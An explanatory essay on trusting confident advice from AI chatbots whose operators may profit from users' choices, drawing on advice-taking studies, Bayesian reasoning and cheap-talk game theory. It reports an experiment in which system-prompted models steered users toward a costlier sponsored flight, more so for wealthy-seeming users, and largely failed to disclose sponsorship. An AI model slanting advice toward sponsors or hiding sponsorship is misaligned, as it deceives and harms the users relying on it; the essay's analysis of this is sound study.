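# How people weigh confident advice from AI systems whose incentives may differ from theirs

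## What makes confident advice worth following

In advice-taking, a person who has to decide, the advisee, combines their own opinion with a recommendation from someone else, the adviser. Psychologists usually study this by having people guess a number, hear another guess and then revise their own. Economists have studied what happens when the adviser gains from a particular choice. Both lines of research are now relevant to AI systems, because people ask chatbots about their health, work and money, and some chatbot companies earn money from advertisers who want to influence what those people buy.

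Suppose a woman has £10,000 to save for five years and has narrowed her options to two savings products. She asks a chatbot which is better, and it replies that the second certainly is. The company that runs the chatbot may earn a commission if she chooses that product, but she has no way of knowing whether it does.

The details are invented, but the setting is close to current practice. Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had opened its chatbot to some financial advertising, under rules that had changed four times since March. Around the start of December, New York's financial regulator asked firms how consumers and financial institutions use AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reported that the regulator had already found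 institutions using such agents to give personalised financial advice. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reported that it also wants to know who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or a bank account.

The saver can go by how sure the chatbot sounds, how often it has been right before, and who she suspects gains from her choice. Stated confidence is the easiest to observe, since it comes with the advice. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that confidence and accuracy often went together in earlier experiments, so advisees may have been rational to treat a confident adviser as an expert. But in some of those experiments the adviser earned a reward when the advisee got the answer right, whereas many professional advisers earn theirs when people follow the advice, whether or not it is accurate.

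A track record is harder to get, because someone has to find out how the earlier advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for assigned answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. The saver also lacks feedback when she has to decide. She will get it in five years, and even then she will see only how two products did over one period.

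A user can only guess at the motive behind a recommendation, because she can't tell from the wording of the reply whether the operator profits from it.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

To say whether people follow advice too much or too little, researchers need a measure of how much they follow it. The usual one is the weight of advice, which requires the advisee to give an estimate before hearing the adviser and another one afterwards:

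weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the saver first guesses that the second product will earn her £1,500 over the five years. The chatbot estimates £2,000, and she settles on £1,650. She has moved £150 of the £500 between her guess and the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

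If the chatbot's enthusiasm puts her off and she lowers her estimate to £1,400, the formula gives −0.2. Sah and colleagues take the absolute value of both differences, which changes her score to +0.2, the same as for someone who moved slightly towards the advice. Other researchers count any move away from the advice as zero. Neither method distinguishes the people whom an adviser has repelled, which is a drawback in a study of distrust.

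People tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, as Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found. That puts the typical weight of advice below 0.5. Whether this is a mistake depends on the adviser. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to split the difference, because the errors partly cancel. Now let the adviser's estimate also carry a slant whose direction and size the advisee does not know. Write σ for the typical size of each person's honest error and *d* for the typical size of the slant. The weight that makes the expected squared error smallest is then

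σ² ÷ (2σ² + *d*²)

With no slant this comes to one half. With a slant as large as the honest error it falls to a third, and with a slant twice that size to a sixth. So a low weight of advice may be stubbornness, or it may be the right amount of discounting, and the number alone does not settle which. (If the saver knew that the chatbot always added £200, she could subtract £200 and go back to splitting the difference.)

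Much of the advice that people get from chatbots isn't numerical, so researchers can't measure reliance by how far someone's estimate moves towards it. When the advice is a choice between two products, they can count how many people switch to the recommended one. For longer written advice, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured how closely participants' text resembled the AI system's. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day, with a $10 bonus for the most complete plan, and could draw on a ChatGPT plan from which the researchers had deleted one key step. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the text thoroughly and overlooked missing information. Heavy reliance led to these oversights even though nobody stood to gain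 from misleading the participants.

### Calibration

Weight of advice describes the advisee, and the matching measure for the adviser is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Across many claims made with 80% confidence, a calibrated adviser is right about 80% of the time. Checking this requires a list of the adviser's past claims, sorted by confidence, with their outcomes. The figures below are invented.

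| Stated confidence | Number of claims | Correct claims, calibrated adviser | Correct claims, overconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 26 (52%) |
| 80% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| 100% | 50 | 50 (100%) | 35 (70%) |

The overconfident adviser is still of some use because its accuracy rises with its confidence. Anyone who has the table can read "100%" as 70%. An adviser who attaches 50% to every claim and is right half the time would be perfectly calibrated but tell the advisee nothing about which claims are true. Some psychologists therefore also want an adviser's confidence to distinguish true claims from false ones. Sah and colleagues quote an earlier description of good calibration as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong".

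A good overall record can also hide a conflict of interest, in which the adviser, or whoever runs it, gains from a choice that may not be best for the advisee. Imagine a chatbot that has made 1,000 claims with 90% confidence. In 950 of them no money was at stake, and it was right in 855, exactly 90%. In the other 50 it recommended a sponsored product, and it was right in only 25. Its overall accuracy is 88%. Almost anyone would call that well calibrated, but the saver can't rely on the overall figure, because their question may be one where the chatbot recommends a sponsored product.

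### When "certain" counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a benchmark for how far the saver should move. The evidence in this case is that the chatbot called its claim certain. What matters is how often it would use that word if the claim were true and how often if the claim were false:

chance that the claim is true, given "certain" = (*p* × *t*) ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

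Here *p* is her belief before she asked, *t* is how often the adviser says "certain" when such a claim is true, and *f* is how often it does so when such a claim is false. If *t* and *f* are equal, they cancel and her belief doesn't change. Confidence is evidence only if the adviser expresses it more often about true claims than about false ones.

Suppose a customer has no idea which of two products is better, so she gives each a 50% chance. An honest adviser says "certain" in 90% of the cases where the claim is true and in 10% of those where it is false. When she hears "certain" from this adviser, her belief in the claim should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), which is 90%. A conflicted adviser always says "certain" about the product that pays the adviser, whether or not it is better. Both rates are then 100%, so her belief should stay at 50%.

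Her confidence in the second product should not drop below 50% either. The conflicted adviser would have praised it whatever its merits, so the praise is not evidence against it. She would need another reason to go lower, such as knowing that the products with the highest commissions tend to be the worse ones. That knowledge would change her starting belief before the chatbot answered.

In practice she does not know which kind of adviser she has. If both kinds are equally likely, she averages how often each says "certain". The word then comes up in 95% of true cases and 55% of false ones, so her belief should rise to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.55), or about 63%. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the adviser is conflicted, her belief should rise to 83%, which is still seven points lower than if she knew the adviser was honest.

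Hearing "certain" should also change her view of the adviser. The honest adviser says it only half the time over true and false claims together, while the conflicted one always does, so hearing it raises the probability that her adviser is conflicted from a half to two thirds. If she asks about four unrelated choices and hears "certain" each time, that probability rises to 16 in 17, even though she hasn't learned how any of the choices turned out. Her belief in the fourth claim should then be about 52%.

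Suspicion should not weaken the effect of an expression of doubt, because in this example only the honest adviser ever declines to say "certain". It does so in 10% of true cases and 90% of false ones. If the chatbot had hedged about the second product, her belief in it should have fallen to 10%.

The saver's three clues also play different roles in the calculation. The word "certain" is the signal, a track record would let her estimate the two rates, and the suspected motive helps her judge how likely those rates are to apply to this question. To interpret the signal properly, she needs at least a guess about the track record and the motive.

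This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that a conflicted adviser always sounds certain. A shrewd adviser would notice that constant certainty reveals its conflict of interest, and would sometimes hedge. The cheap-talk model from game theory describes what such an adviser can still credibly convey when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the advisee cannot verify them.

### Where an AI adviser's incentives come from

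A human salesperson wants the commission, while it is far from clear that a chatbot wants anything. The argument above applies either way. A website that ranks savings accounts by the commission they pay has no desires, yet its top recommendation is as uninformative as the conflicted adviser's "certain". Here, an AI adviser has incentives if something other than the user's interest shapes its answers. That influence can come from the operator's revenue, from instructions the user does not see, or from training.

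Revenue is the most familiar source of differing incentives. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertising helps fund the free and low-cost versions of the chatbot, and promises that ads are clearly labelled and do not influence the answers. If that holds, the ads do not make the advice less valuable. Advice becomes less trustworthy when payment affects the answer. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising, gives the example of a sponsored product comparison that favours a product less suited to the user. It adds that a more capable model, which understands a user's needs better, can also match advertisements to those needs better.

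An operator's revenue incentives can affect a model's answers through, for example, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and the user normally never sees. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested but did not require prioritising certain airlines. The models then had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

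The models also tended to recommend the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off, 64% of the time on average against 49% for users who seemed poor. Claude 4.5 Opus seldom recommended the expensive flight, but in a separate test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. Developers have since replaced several of these models, and the percentages may not apply to their successors. The experiment does show that a line or two of text can give a model's advice a commercial slant. An operator can add or remove that text at any time without retraining the model, so even last month's track record may not apply to the advice it gives now.

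Users have some defence against AI systems that favour sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication on twelve models, found that a short request added by the user removed this preference in all of them. The remedy did not apply to sponsored products that would harm the user. Users also have to suspect a slant before they would think to add such a request.

Training can shift an AI adviser's answers even without a sponsor. Developers reward language models for answers that score well on tests or that human raters approve of. If confident wording is rewarded more than an honest "I don't know", training will make confident wording more common, including in wrong answers. Jones and colleagues list both training problems and deliberate misuse among the reasons an AI system's goals may differ from its user's.

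A chatbot's habit of sounding certain can affect the saver as much as a suspected commission. Suppose training has left a chatbot saying "certain" in 95% of true cases and 60% of false ones. If she starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, hearing "certain" should raise her confidence to 61% by Bayes' rule, slightly less than if she had heard it from the adviser who had an even chance of being conflicted. Paying for an ad-free plan would not fix this, because the habit is part of the model.

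## What a biased adviser can credibly say in the cheap-talk model

An adviser who gains from a particular choice may still know something useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a rational advisee can believe only vague statements from such an adviser. The statements have to become vaguer as the conflict of interest grows, and beyond a certain point she can believe nothing the adviser says.

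To fit the saver into their model, change her decision a little. She now has to choose what share of her £10,000 to put into the second product, and the chatbot's operator earns more the larger that share is. The best share for her depends on facts that the chatbot has and she lacks. Economists call the adviser the sender, the advisee the receiver, and the unknown fact the state. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the simplest version of the game, which runs as follows:

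1. The state, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adviser sees it.
2. The adviser sends whatever message it likes, at no cost.
3. The advisee hears the message and picks an action, *a*.

The advisee's loss is (*a* − θ)², so her best action equals the state. The adviser's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so the best action for the adviser is higher than the state by *b*, the bias, which both sides know. When the adviser is a chatbot, its loss represents the operator's interests. With *b* = 0.12, the operator would like her to put in exactly £1,200 more than is best for her.

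### Why exact answers fail and vague ones survive

If the saver believed every figure she heard, the chatbot would say 52% when the right share was 40%, and she would do what suits the operator. Once she understands this, she subtracts 12 points from whatever she hears, so the chatbot does better by adding 24. Agreeing on a different code doesn't help. Any code that let her work out the exact right share would include a message meaning "52%", and an adviser who knew that the right share was 40% would send that message. Even when the bias is tiny, therefore, full honesty can't be an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own.

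Suppose the chatbot can send only two messages, "a little" and "a lot", and she invests 13% after the first and 63% after the second. If the right share is 10%, the operator wants her to invest 22%. "A little" leaves her nine points below that, while "a lot" puts her 41 points above it. The operator therefore does better if the chatbot honestly says "a little", because the only exaggeration available overshoots by so much.

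The wording is arbitrary. The adviser could say "it has some merits" instead of "a little", as long as both sides understand the phrase the same way.

### How many messages she can believe

In every equilibrium of this game, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. The decision-maker's best response is to choose the midpoint of that interval. The boundaries are the states at which the adviser is indifferent between the messages for the two neighboring intervals. If it preferred the higher message at a boundary *t*, it would also prefer that message at states slightly below *t*, and would stop sending the lower one there.

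Let the interval below *t* have length *L* and the one above it length *M*. The two messages lead to the actions *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2. The adviser wants *t* + *b*, and it is indifferent only if that point lies halfway between them:

*t* + *b* = *t* + (*M* − *L*) ÷ 4

This gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*. Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so messages become less precise in the direction of the adviser's bias.

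The lengths have to add up to 1. With *N* intervals, that makes the lowest one

(1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) ÷ *N*

long. This has to be positive, so *N* can rise only as long as 2*bN*(*N* − 1) stays below 1.

For *b* = 0.12, that expression is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so there can be at most two intervals. The lower one has length 0.52 ÷ 2 = 0.26, and the other runs from 0.26 to 1. Their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63, are the two responses given above. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each response, so it is indifferent between them. At 0.25 the adviser wants 0.37 and slightly prefers the lower response, and at 0.27 it slightly prefers the higher one.

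The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last column is the root-mean-square distance between her action and the right one.

| Bias *b* | Intervals | Her actions | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0–0.01, 0.01–0.18, 0.18–0.51, 0.51–1 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 0–0.013, 0.013–0.347, 0.347–1 | 0.007, 0.18, 0.673 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 0–0.26, 0.26–1 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.19 |
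| 0.20 | 0–0.10, 0.10–1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

With *b* = 0.08 a third message is possible, but the adviser would use the lowest one in about 1% of cases. Without it, the decision-maker's typical error would rise only from 0.162 to 0.165. At *b* = 0.25 the lower of two intervals shrinks to zero, leaving only babbling, an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and she ignores them.

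Babbling is possible at any level of bias. If she ignores everything, the adviser has no reason to choose its words with care, and if it talks at random she is right to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel showed that both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals, judged before the adviser has seen the state. Afterwards the adviser may disagree. With *b* = 0.12 and a state of 0.40 it wants 0.52, and babbling, which leaves her at 0.50, would suit it better than a credible "a lot". (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

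The uniform state and squared losses make these calculations easy. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proved that with arbitrary finite lists of states, actions and payoffs, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the advisee can do better than under babbling, which means no known algorithm answers that question quickly in every case.

### Who pays for the bias

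A rational advisee does not invest too much on average. With *b* = 0.12, she invests 13% about a quarter of the time and 63% otherwise, which averages 50%, the same as the average right share. But the conflict of interest makes her decisions less accurate, and it leaves the chatbot worse off too. If the chatbot could commit to telling the truth, its expected loss would be *b*², or 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

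She might even do better to let the adviser decide. A chatbot with control of her money would always invest 12 points too much, an error of £1,200, whereas listening carefully and deciding for herself leaves a typical error of about £1,900. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) reports a general result by the economist Wouter Dessein that, in this version of the game, the advisee does better to hand over the decision whenever cheap talk could tell her anything. This argument for obedience holds only if she knows that the bias is small and gives up the power to correct the choice. If she keeps that power, she will want to subtract the 12 points, and the chatbot will have an incentive to add them back.

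### "I am sure"

The state can also be a probability. Suppose θ is the chance, on the chatbot's own information, that the second product is the better one, and *a* is how strongly the saver ends up believing it. If the operator wants her belief to be 12 percentage points too high, the chatbot can credibly convey only two levels of confidence. Whether it says "70%" or "99.9%", she learns only that the probability is above 26%, and her estimate should be 63%.

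Many sellers earn the same commission whether or not the product suits the buyer. An adviser paid this way benefits from the same choice whatever the truth, so the saver learns as little from its "I am sure" as she did from the conflicted adviser's "certain". Occasional hedging would not make its advice more informative, because if a hedge made her more trusting and so more likely to buy, the chatbot would hedge every time. The hedge in the earlier example was informative only because the adviser might have been honest. In repeated dealings, a seller may exaggerate less to protect its reputation, but in a single conversation about a single product, anyone who knows its motive learns nothing from its confidence.

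### Praise for one option at the expense of another

Even this extreme adviser can say something credible if it has more than one thing to talk about. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied experts who know about several matters and whose preferences do not depend on the truth. A salesperson who praises one of two products implicitly talks down the other. If both pay the same commission and the customer might buy either, the salesperson has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

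The argument also covers advisers who care more about one subject than another. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a news network has private information about how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network wants the audience to think both are serious, but it gains four times as much from the first. If the audience took its ranking at face value, the network would always say the first was worse. If the audience expects this slant, though, it can treat "the first scandal matters more" as only weak evidence. Working through the example with uniform distributions gives estimates of about 0.56 for the first scandal and 0.26 for the second after that message, compared with 0.50 for each beforehand. The opposite message gives about 0.44 and 0.74. With the first scandal weighted four times as heavily, both pairs of estimates are worth the same to the network,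 so it has no reason to lie.

An equilibrium in which the expert makes credible comparisons provably exists for any continuous preferences of the expert and any prior beliefs with full support. The audience must, however, know how much weight the expert puts on each option. A seller of two products can credibly tell a saver which is better, but not that both are good or that she should keep her money in the bank.

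Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested comparative advice on 80 students at Indiana University. Half acted as consultants, who knew which of two projects was valuable to a client and which was worthless. The client could follow the recommendation or take an outside option, in which case the consultant earned nothing. The results below come from the last five of ten rounds in each condition. "Falsely recommended" is the share of cases in which the consultant recommended this project even though the other was better.

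| Commissions | A falsely recommended | B falsely recommended | Advice for A accepted | Advice for B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and the client knows | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Double for A, and the client knows | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden: consultant paid double for A | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Hidden: consultant paid equally | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |

When commissions were equal, most consultants were honest, and clients accepted 79% of all recommendations. Without advice, a client who cared only about expected payoff would have chosen one of the projects half the time.

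In theory, doubling the commission on A should make clients accept advice for A half as often, so that neither recommendation pays better. Clients came close to this. They accepted advice for A 45% of the time and advice for B 77% of the time, so recommending A earned an average of 90% of a single commission (2 × 45%), compared with 77% for B. Although recommending A still paid slightly more, most consultants who knew that B was better recommended B, which suggests that many of them disliked lying.

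The hidden condition most resembles a conversation with a commercial chatbot. Each consultant had a 50% chance of earning double for A, and the client could not tell whether theirs did. Consultants with equal commissions then recommended B in 51% of the cases where A was better, because recommending A looked suspicious and might have driven the client away. Clients did not seem to allow for this enough when advised to choose B. All the students went through the conditions in the same order, so learning may explain some of the change. But in each of the four sessions, these false recommendations for B were more common than when commissions were known to be equal.

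### When lying has a cost

Lying often leaves real advisers worse off. Kartik's examples are penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying records and a dislike of lying. In his version of the game, messages have literal meanings, and an adviser who misstates the true state loses more payoff the larger the lie. In his main example the loss is *k* × (claim − truth)², where *k* sets how heavily lies are penalized.

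The adviser exaggerates anyway. Take *b* = 0.25, a bias at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and *k* = 0.25. Solving Kartik's equations for these values shows that an adviser who sees a state of 0.10 claims about 0.48. The advisee knows how much to take off and correctly concludes that the state is 0.10. The exaggeration hurts the adviser, but it would do worse by truthfully claiming 0.10, because the advisee would then take the state to be almost zero.

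This code stops working at the top of the scale. To stand out from advisers with lower states, each adviser has to claim more than they do, but no claim can exceed 1. In this example, every adviser with a state above roughly 0.28 claims 1. She can therefore work out the exact state from a low claim, but a claim of 1 could mean any state in that range, which covers nearly three quarters of all cases. Confidence has a similar ceiling, at 100%. If misreporting confidence works the same way, she can learn more from a chatbot when it expresses doubt than when it claims to be certain.

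Even so, she is better off than under pure cheap talk, where an adviser with a bias *b* of 0.25 or more can convey no information. Kartik finds that with a lying cost of *k*, some information gets through as long as *b* is below *k* + 0.25. As *k* grows very large, the adviser's claims approach the truth.

### Credulous advisees

So far, everyone in the audience has accounted for the adviser's bias. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, instead assume that a share α of the audience takes every claim literally. The adviser speaks to everyone at once and cares about the average response, so it overstates the truth by *b* ÷ α.

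Say a product will earn £1,500 and the operator wants customers to expect £1,620 on average, so *b* is £120. If 30% of customers are credulous, the chatbot forecasts £1,900. Credulous customers believe the forecast, and the others subtract £400 and expect £1,500, so the average is £1,620. The operator has no reason to exaggerate more, because that would push the average above its target.

If only 10% are credulous, the forecast rises to £2,700. When fewer people are credulous, each of them is misled more, because the operator has to get its whole £120 from a smaller group. Because these people are fooled, the sceptics learn the exact truth, which they could not get from pure cheap talk.

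The exact formula holds only on a scale without an upper limit, such as a price forecast. On a bounded scale, according to Kartik, credulous advisees affect the adviser much as a lying cost does, because an exaggeration they believe can push them further than the adviser wants. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, also found that when some advisees are credulous, the adviser's language is inflated and the resulting action is biased, but the information is more precise than when every advisee is strategic.

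Credulous investors also change the case for regulation. If every investor were rational, a bank would gain from separating its researchers from its sales staff, so regulators would not need to require it. When some investors take advice at face value, the bank profits from the conflict of interest. Kartik and colleagues argue that compulsory separation would then protect credulous investors without affecting those who can decode the advice.

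Unlike a stock analyst, a chatbot writes a separate reply to each customer. If it could tell which customers were credulous, it could overstate the return to them by only £120 and get exactly the response it wanted. Its replies to sceptics would then no longer have to work on credulous customers too, so sceptics would again learn only which interval the return fell in, or nothing at all if the chatbot babbled.

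### An adviser that overrates its own information

An adviser's confidence can mislead even when the adviser earns no commission. *Confidence and competence in communication* (Kawamura, 2015) models an adviser who receives a signal that is either the true state or pure noise. The adviser and advisee disagree about how likely the signal is to be true, and each knows what the other thinks. An overconfident adviser thinks the signal is more likely to be true than the advisee does.

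Suppose the chatbot treats its signal as certainly right, while the saver gives it a 60% chance of being right. The signal is 0.70. If the chatbot reported 0.70 and she believed that this was its signal, she would act on 0.62, which is closer to the middle of the scale. The chatbot's only goal is to get her to do what it judges best for her, so it would have to report 0.83 to get her to 0.70. With a signal of 0.30, it would have to report 0.17. It exaggerates in both directions to make up for her discounting.

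The equilibrium again consists of intervals, but the widest are now at the two ends. With these numbers, the strongest endorsement covers every signal from about 0.61 to 1, while the chatbot can report signals near 0.5 quite precisely. As the overconfidence becomes extreme, the adviser can credibly say little more than yes or no.

When the adviser is also biased, a little overconfidence can help it give informative advice. A chatbot biased toward her investing too much has an incentive to overstate low signals, and overconfidence gives it an incentive to understate them, so the two incentives partly cancel. If both sides put the chance that the signal is right at *p*, informative advice requires a bias below *p* ÷ 4. If the adviser puts it at a higher figure *c*, the limit becomes (2*c* − *p*) ÷ 4. With *p* = 0.6, raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.8 moves the limit from 0.15 to 0.25. In Kawamura's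 model, the advisee knows about the overconfidence and corrects for it, so this result doesn't justify taking an overconfident adviser at its word.

### Where AI advisers depart from the model

All the calculations in which the advisee corrects for *b* assume that she knows its value. A chatbot user usually has to guess, and one who guesses 0.05 when the bias is 0.20 will think the advice can have three distinct meanings when it can have only two. Uncertainty about motives can also make an unbiased adviser's advice less useful, as it did among the Indiana students.

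The model's ban on checkable arguments also fits chatbots poorly. Chatbots give reasons, quote fees and link to documents, and a user can look some of these up. In models where an adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them, customers can draw conclusions from silence. The seller of the cheapest product shows its fee, so customers assume that sellers who don't show theirs charge more. The next cheapest then has a reason to show its fee too, and so on until only the most expensive has anything to hide. Kartik contrasts this complete disclosure with the babbling that cheap talk produces when the conflict is large. Disclosure works this way only if the user knows which facts the chatbot could have supplied and notices that one is missing. A good argument for the second product therefore deserves weight in proportion to how much of it she can check, and "I am certain" adds nothing to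 it. A second adviser with a different interest could do some of the checking for her.

The model's least secure assumption is that the adviser is strategic. Crawford and Sobel's adviser anticipates how the advisee will read each message and sends the one that benefits it most. A language model that only follows its instructions need not behave that way. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the adviser's role, the models tended to report the true state plus their bias, so anyone who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state. But an operator could produce much the same behaviour as a strategic adviser, without any such reasoning by the chatbot, by testing different wordings and keeping whichever sold most.

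## The cheap-talk game played by people and by language models

When people play this game for money, the adviser's messages reveal less the further apart the two sides' interests are, as the theory predicts. But advisers reveal more than they would in equilibrium, and advisees trust them more than they should. Language models in the adviser's role also reveal far more than the equilibrium allows.

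Cai and Wang ran the game mainly with UCLA undergraduates and reported the results in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2006. In each round a computer picked a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the adviser. The adviser either sent the advisee one of those numbers or chose a set of them from which the computer drew the message. The advisee then picked a whole number from 1 to 9, earning 110 points for matching the secret number and fewer the further away her pick was. The adviser earned points the same way, except that the adviser's target was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 above the secret number. Both players knew this gap. No two people played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

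The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what people did. A correlation of 1 means two numbers track each other perfectly, and 0 means they don't track each other at all.

| Gap | What the adviser reveals in equilibrium | Secret number and message: predicted, actual | Message and choice: predicted, actual | Secret number and choice: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
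| 1.2 | Whether it is 1–3 or 5–9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 or higher | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

With a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the advisee should choose 5 every time. That would have earned her 71.6 points a round on average. Real advisees listened and earned 65.8, while advisers earned 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5.

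The advisees were right to listen, because the messages did contain information, but they took the messages too literally. When the message was "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. So an advisee who took "5" literally could expect about 70 points, and one who chose 3 could expect about 80. People could have learned this, because a summary after each round showed them the secret number. Yet in a session of 31 rounds with a gap of 4, Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning.

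Later experiments have mostly found the same. Blume, Lai and Lim (2020), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, call over-communication a persistent theme, meaning that advisers are more truthful and advisees more credulous than theory predicts. One experiment they describe, by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, more closely resembles a sale. Sellers knew the quality of an asset and could tell buyers that it was low, medium or high. In theory, buyers should have ignored them and the market should have collapsed. Instead, buyers often believed the sellers' optimistic claims and bid more than the asset was worth. As a result, more sales went through, largely at the expense of the gullible buyers.

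### Honesty or limited reasoning

One explanation for the advisers' honesty is that people dislike lying, as in Kartik's model. Another is that they think only a step or two ahead. Cai and Wang worked through the second explanation, starting with an adviser who tells the truth and an advisee who believes it. With a gap of 4, an adviser who expects to be believed adds 4, and so says "5" when the number is 1. An advisee who expects this subtracts 4. An adviser who expects the subtraction says "9" whatever the number is, and an advisee who expects that ignores the message and chooses 5.

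A few steps of reasoning lead to babbling, but people who stop earlier send messages that still carry information. About three quarters of the participants behaved consistently enough to fit one of these types. The message "5" also seems to come from a mixture of types, since truthful advisers send it when the number is 5 and those who add 4 send it when the number is 1.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the two explanations against each other with 240 students in Hong Kong. In equilibrium, advisers in their game reveal nothing about whether a colour is blue or green. In the main version, 160 of the students played in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each teammate wrote down what they expected the other side to do and what their own team should do. The computer then picked one teammate's choice at random, which gave both a reason to argue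 for what they really thought best.

Advisers revealed more than that, and their written comments suggest why. Most chose the message that served them best given what they expected advisees to do, but those expectations didn't match the equilibrium. For example, an adviser who saw blue gained from being believed, so self-interest was enough reason to say "blue".

The same students also did a task with nobody on the other side to deceive. They were asked to report the lower of two dice rolls, and they earned more money for higher reports. Their truthfulness in this task did little to predict their truthfulness as advisers. Concern for the other side didn't seem to matter either. Advisers knew which rounds counted towards the other team's pay, but Lafky and colleagues found no sign that this affected their messages.

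Other evidence also favours limited reasoning, though it doesn't rule out a dislike of lying. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found over-communication in Taiwan too, but people came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three states instead of five. Blume and colleagues report an estimate by the economist Daniel Wood that both causes play a role, with limited reasoning playing the larger one. They also describe an eye-tracking study in which advisers' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or the effort of working out what to say.

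The cause matters for commercial advice because if people are candid only because they haven't thought the game through, their candour may fade with practice. In an experiment with two advisers whose biases were private, Minozzi and Woon (2016) found that the advisers exaggerated more over time and communication broke down. A company can gain this experience much faster than a student in a laboratory, since it can try a sales pitch on thousands of customers.

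### Advisers who write their own messages

In most of these experiments, advisers could send only a number or a fixed phrase. That might have produced the over-communication, because it's hard to be vague when you have to name a number. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 people in Pittsburgh. Some advisers picked a number with a slider, while others typed whatever they liked. The secret number lay between −100 and 100, and the adviser wanted the advisee to choose a number 40 or 80 higher. These gaps correspond to biases of 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so in theory advisers could reveal very little with the smaller gap and nothing with the larger one.

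Although advisers were free to be vague, about 72% of their typed messages gave a precise figure. According to the theory, an informative message should convey a range, but only 4% gave one. Another 13% were loosely worded and 11% had no relevant content. Advisers also appealed to fairness (16%) or to their own honesty (11%). One typed that the target was 75 and added, "can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee".

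Advisees' choices tracked the secret number more closely with typed messages than with the slider (correlations of 0.64 and 0.47). But advisers got most of the benefit. With the larger gap, typing raised the adviser's earnings by an average of $1.16 a round. The advisee's earnings rose by $0.14, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero.

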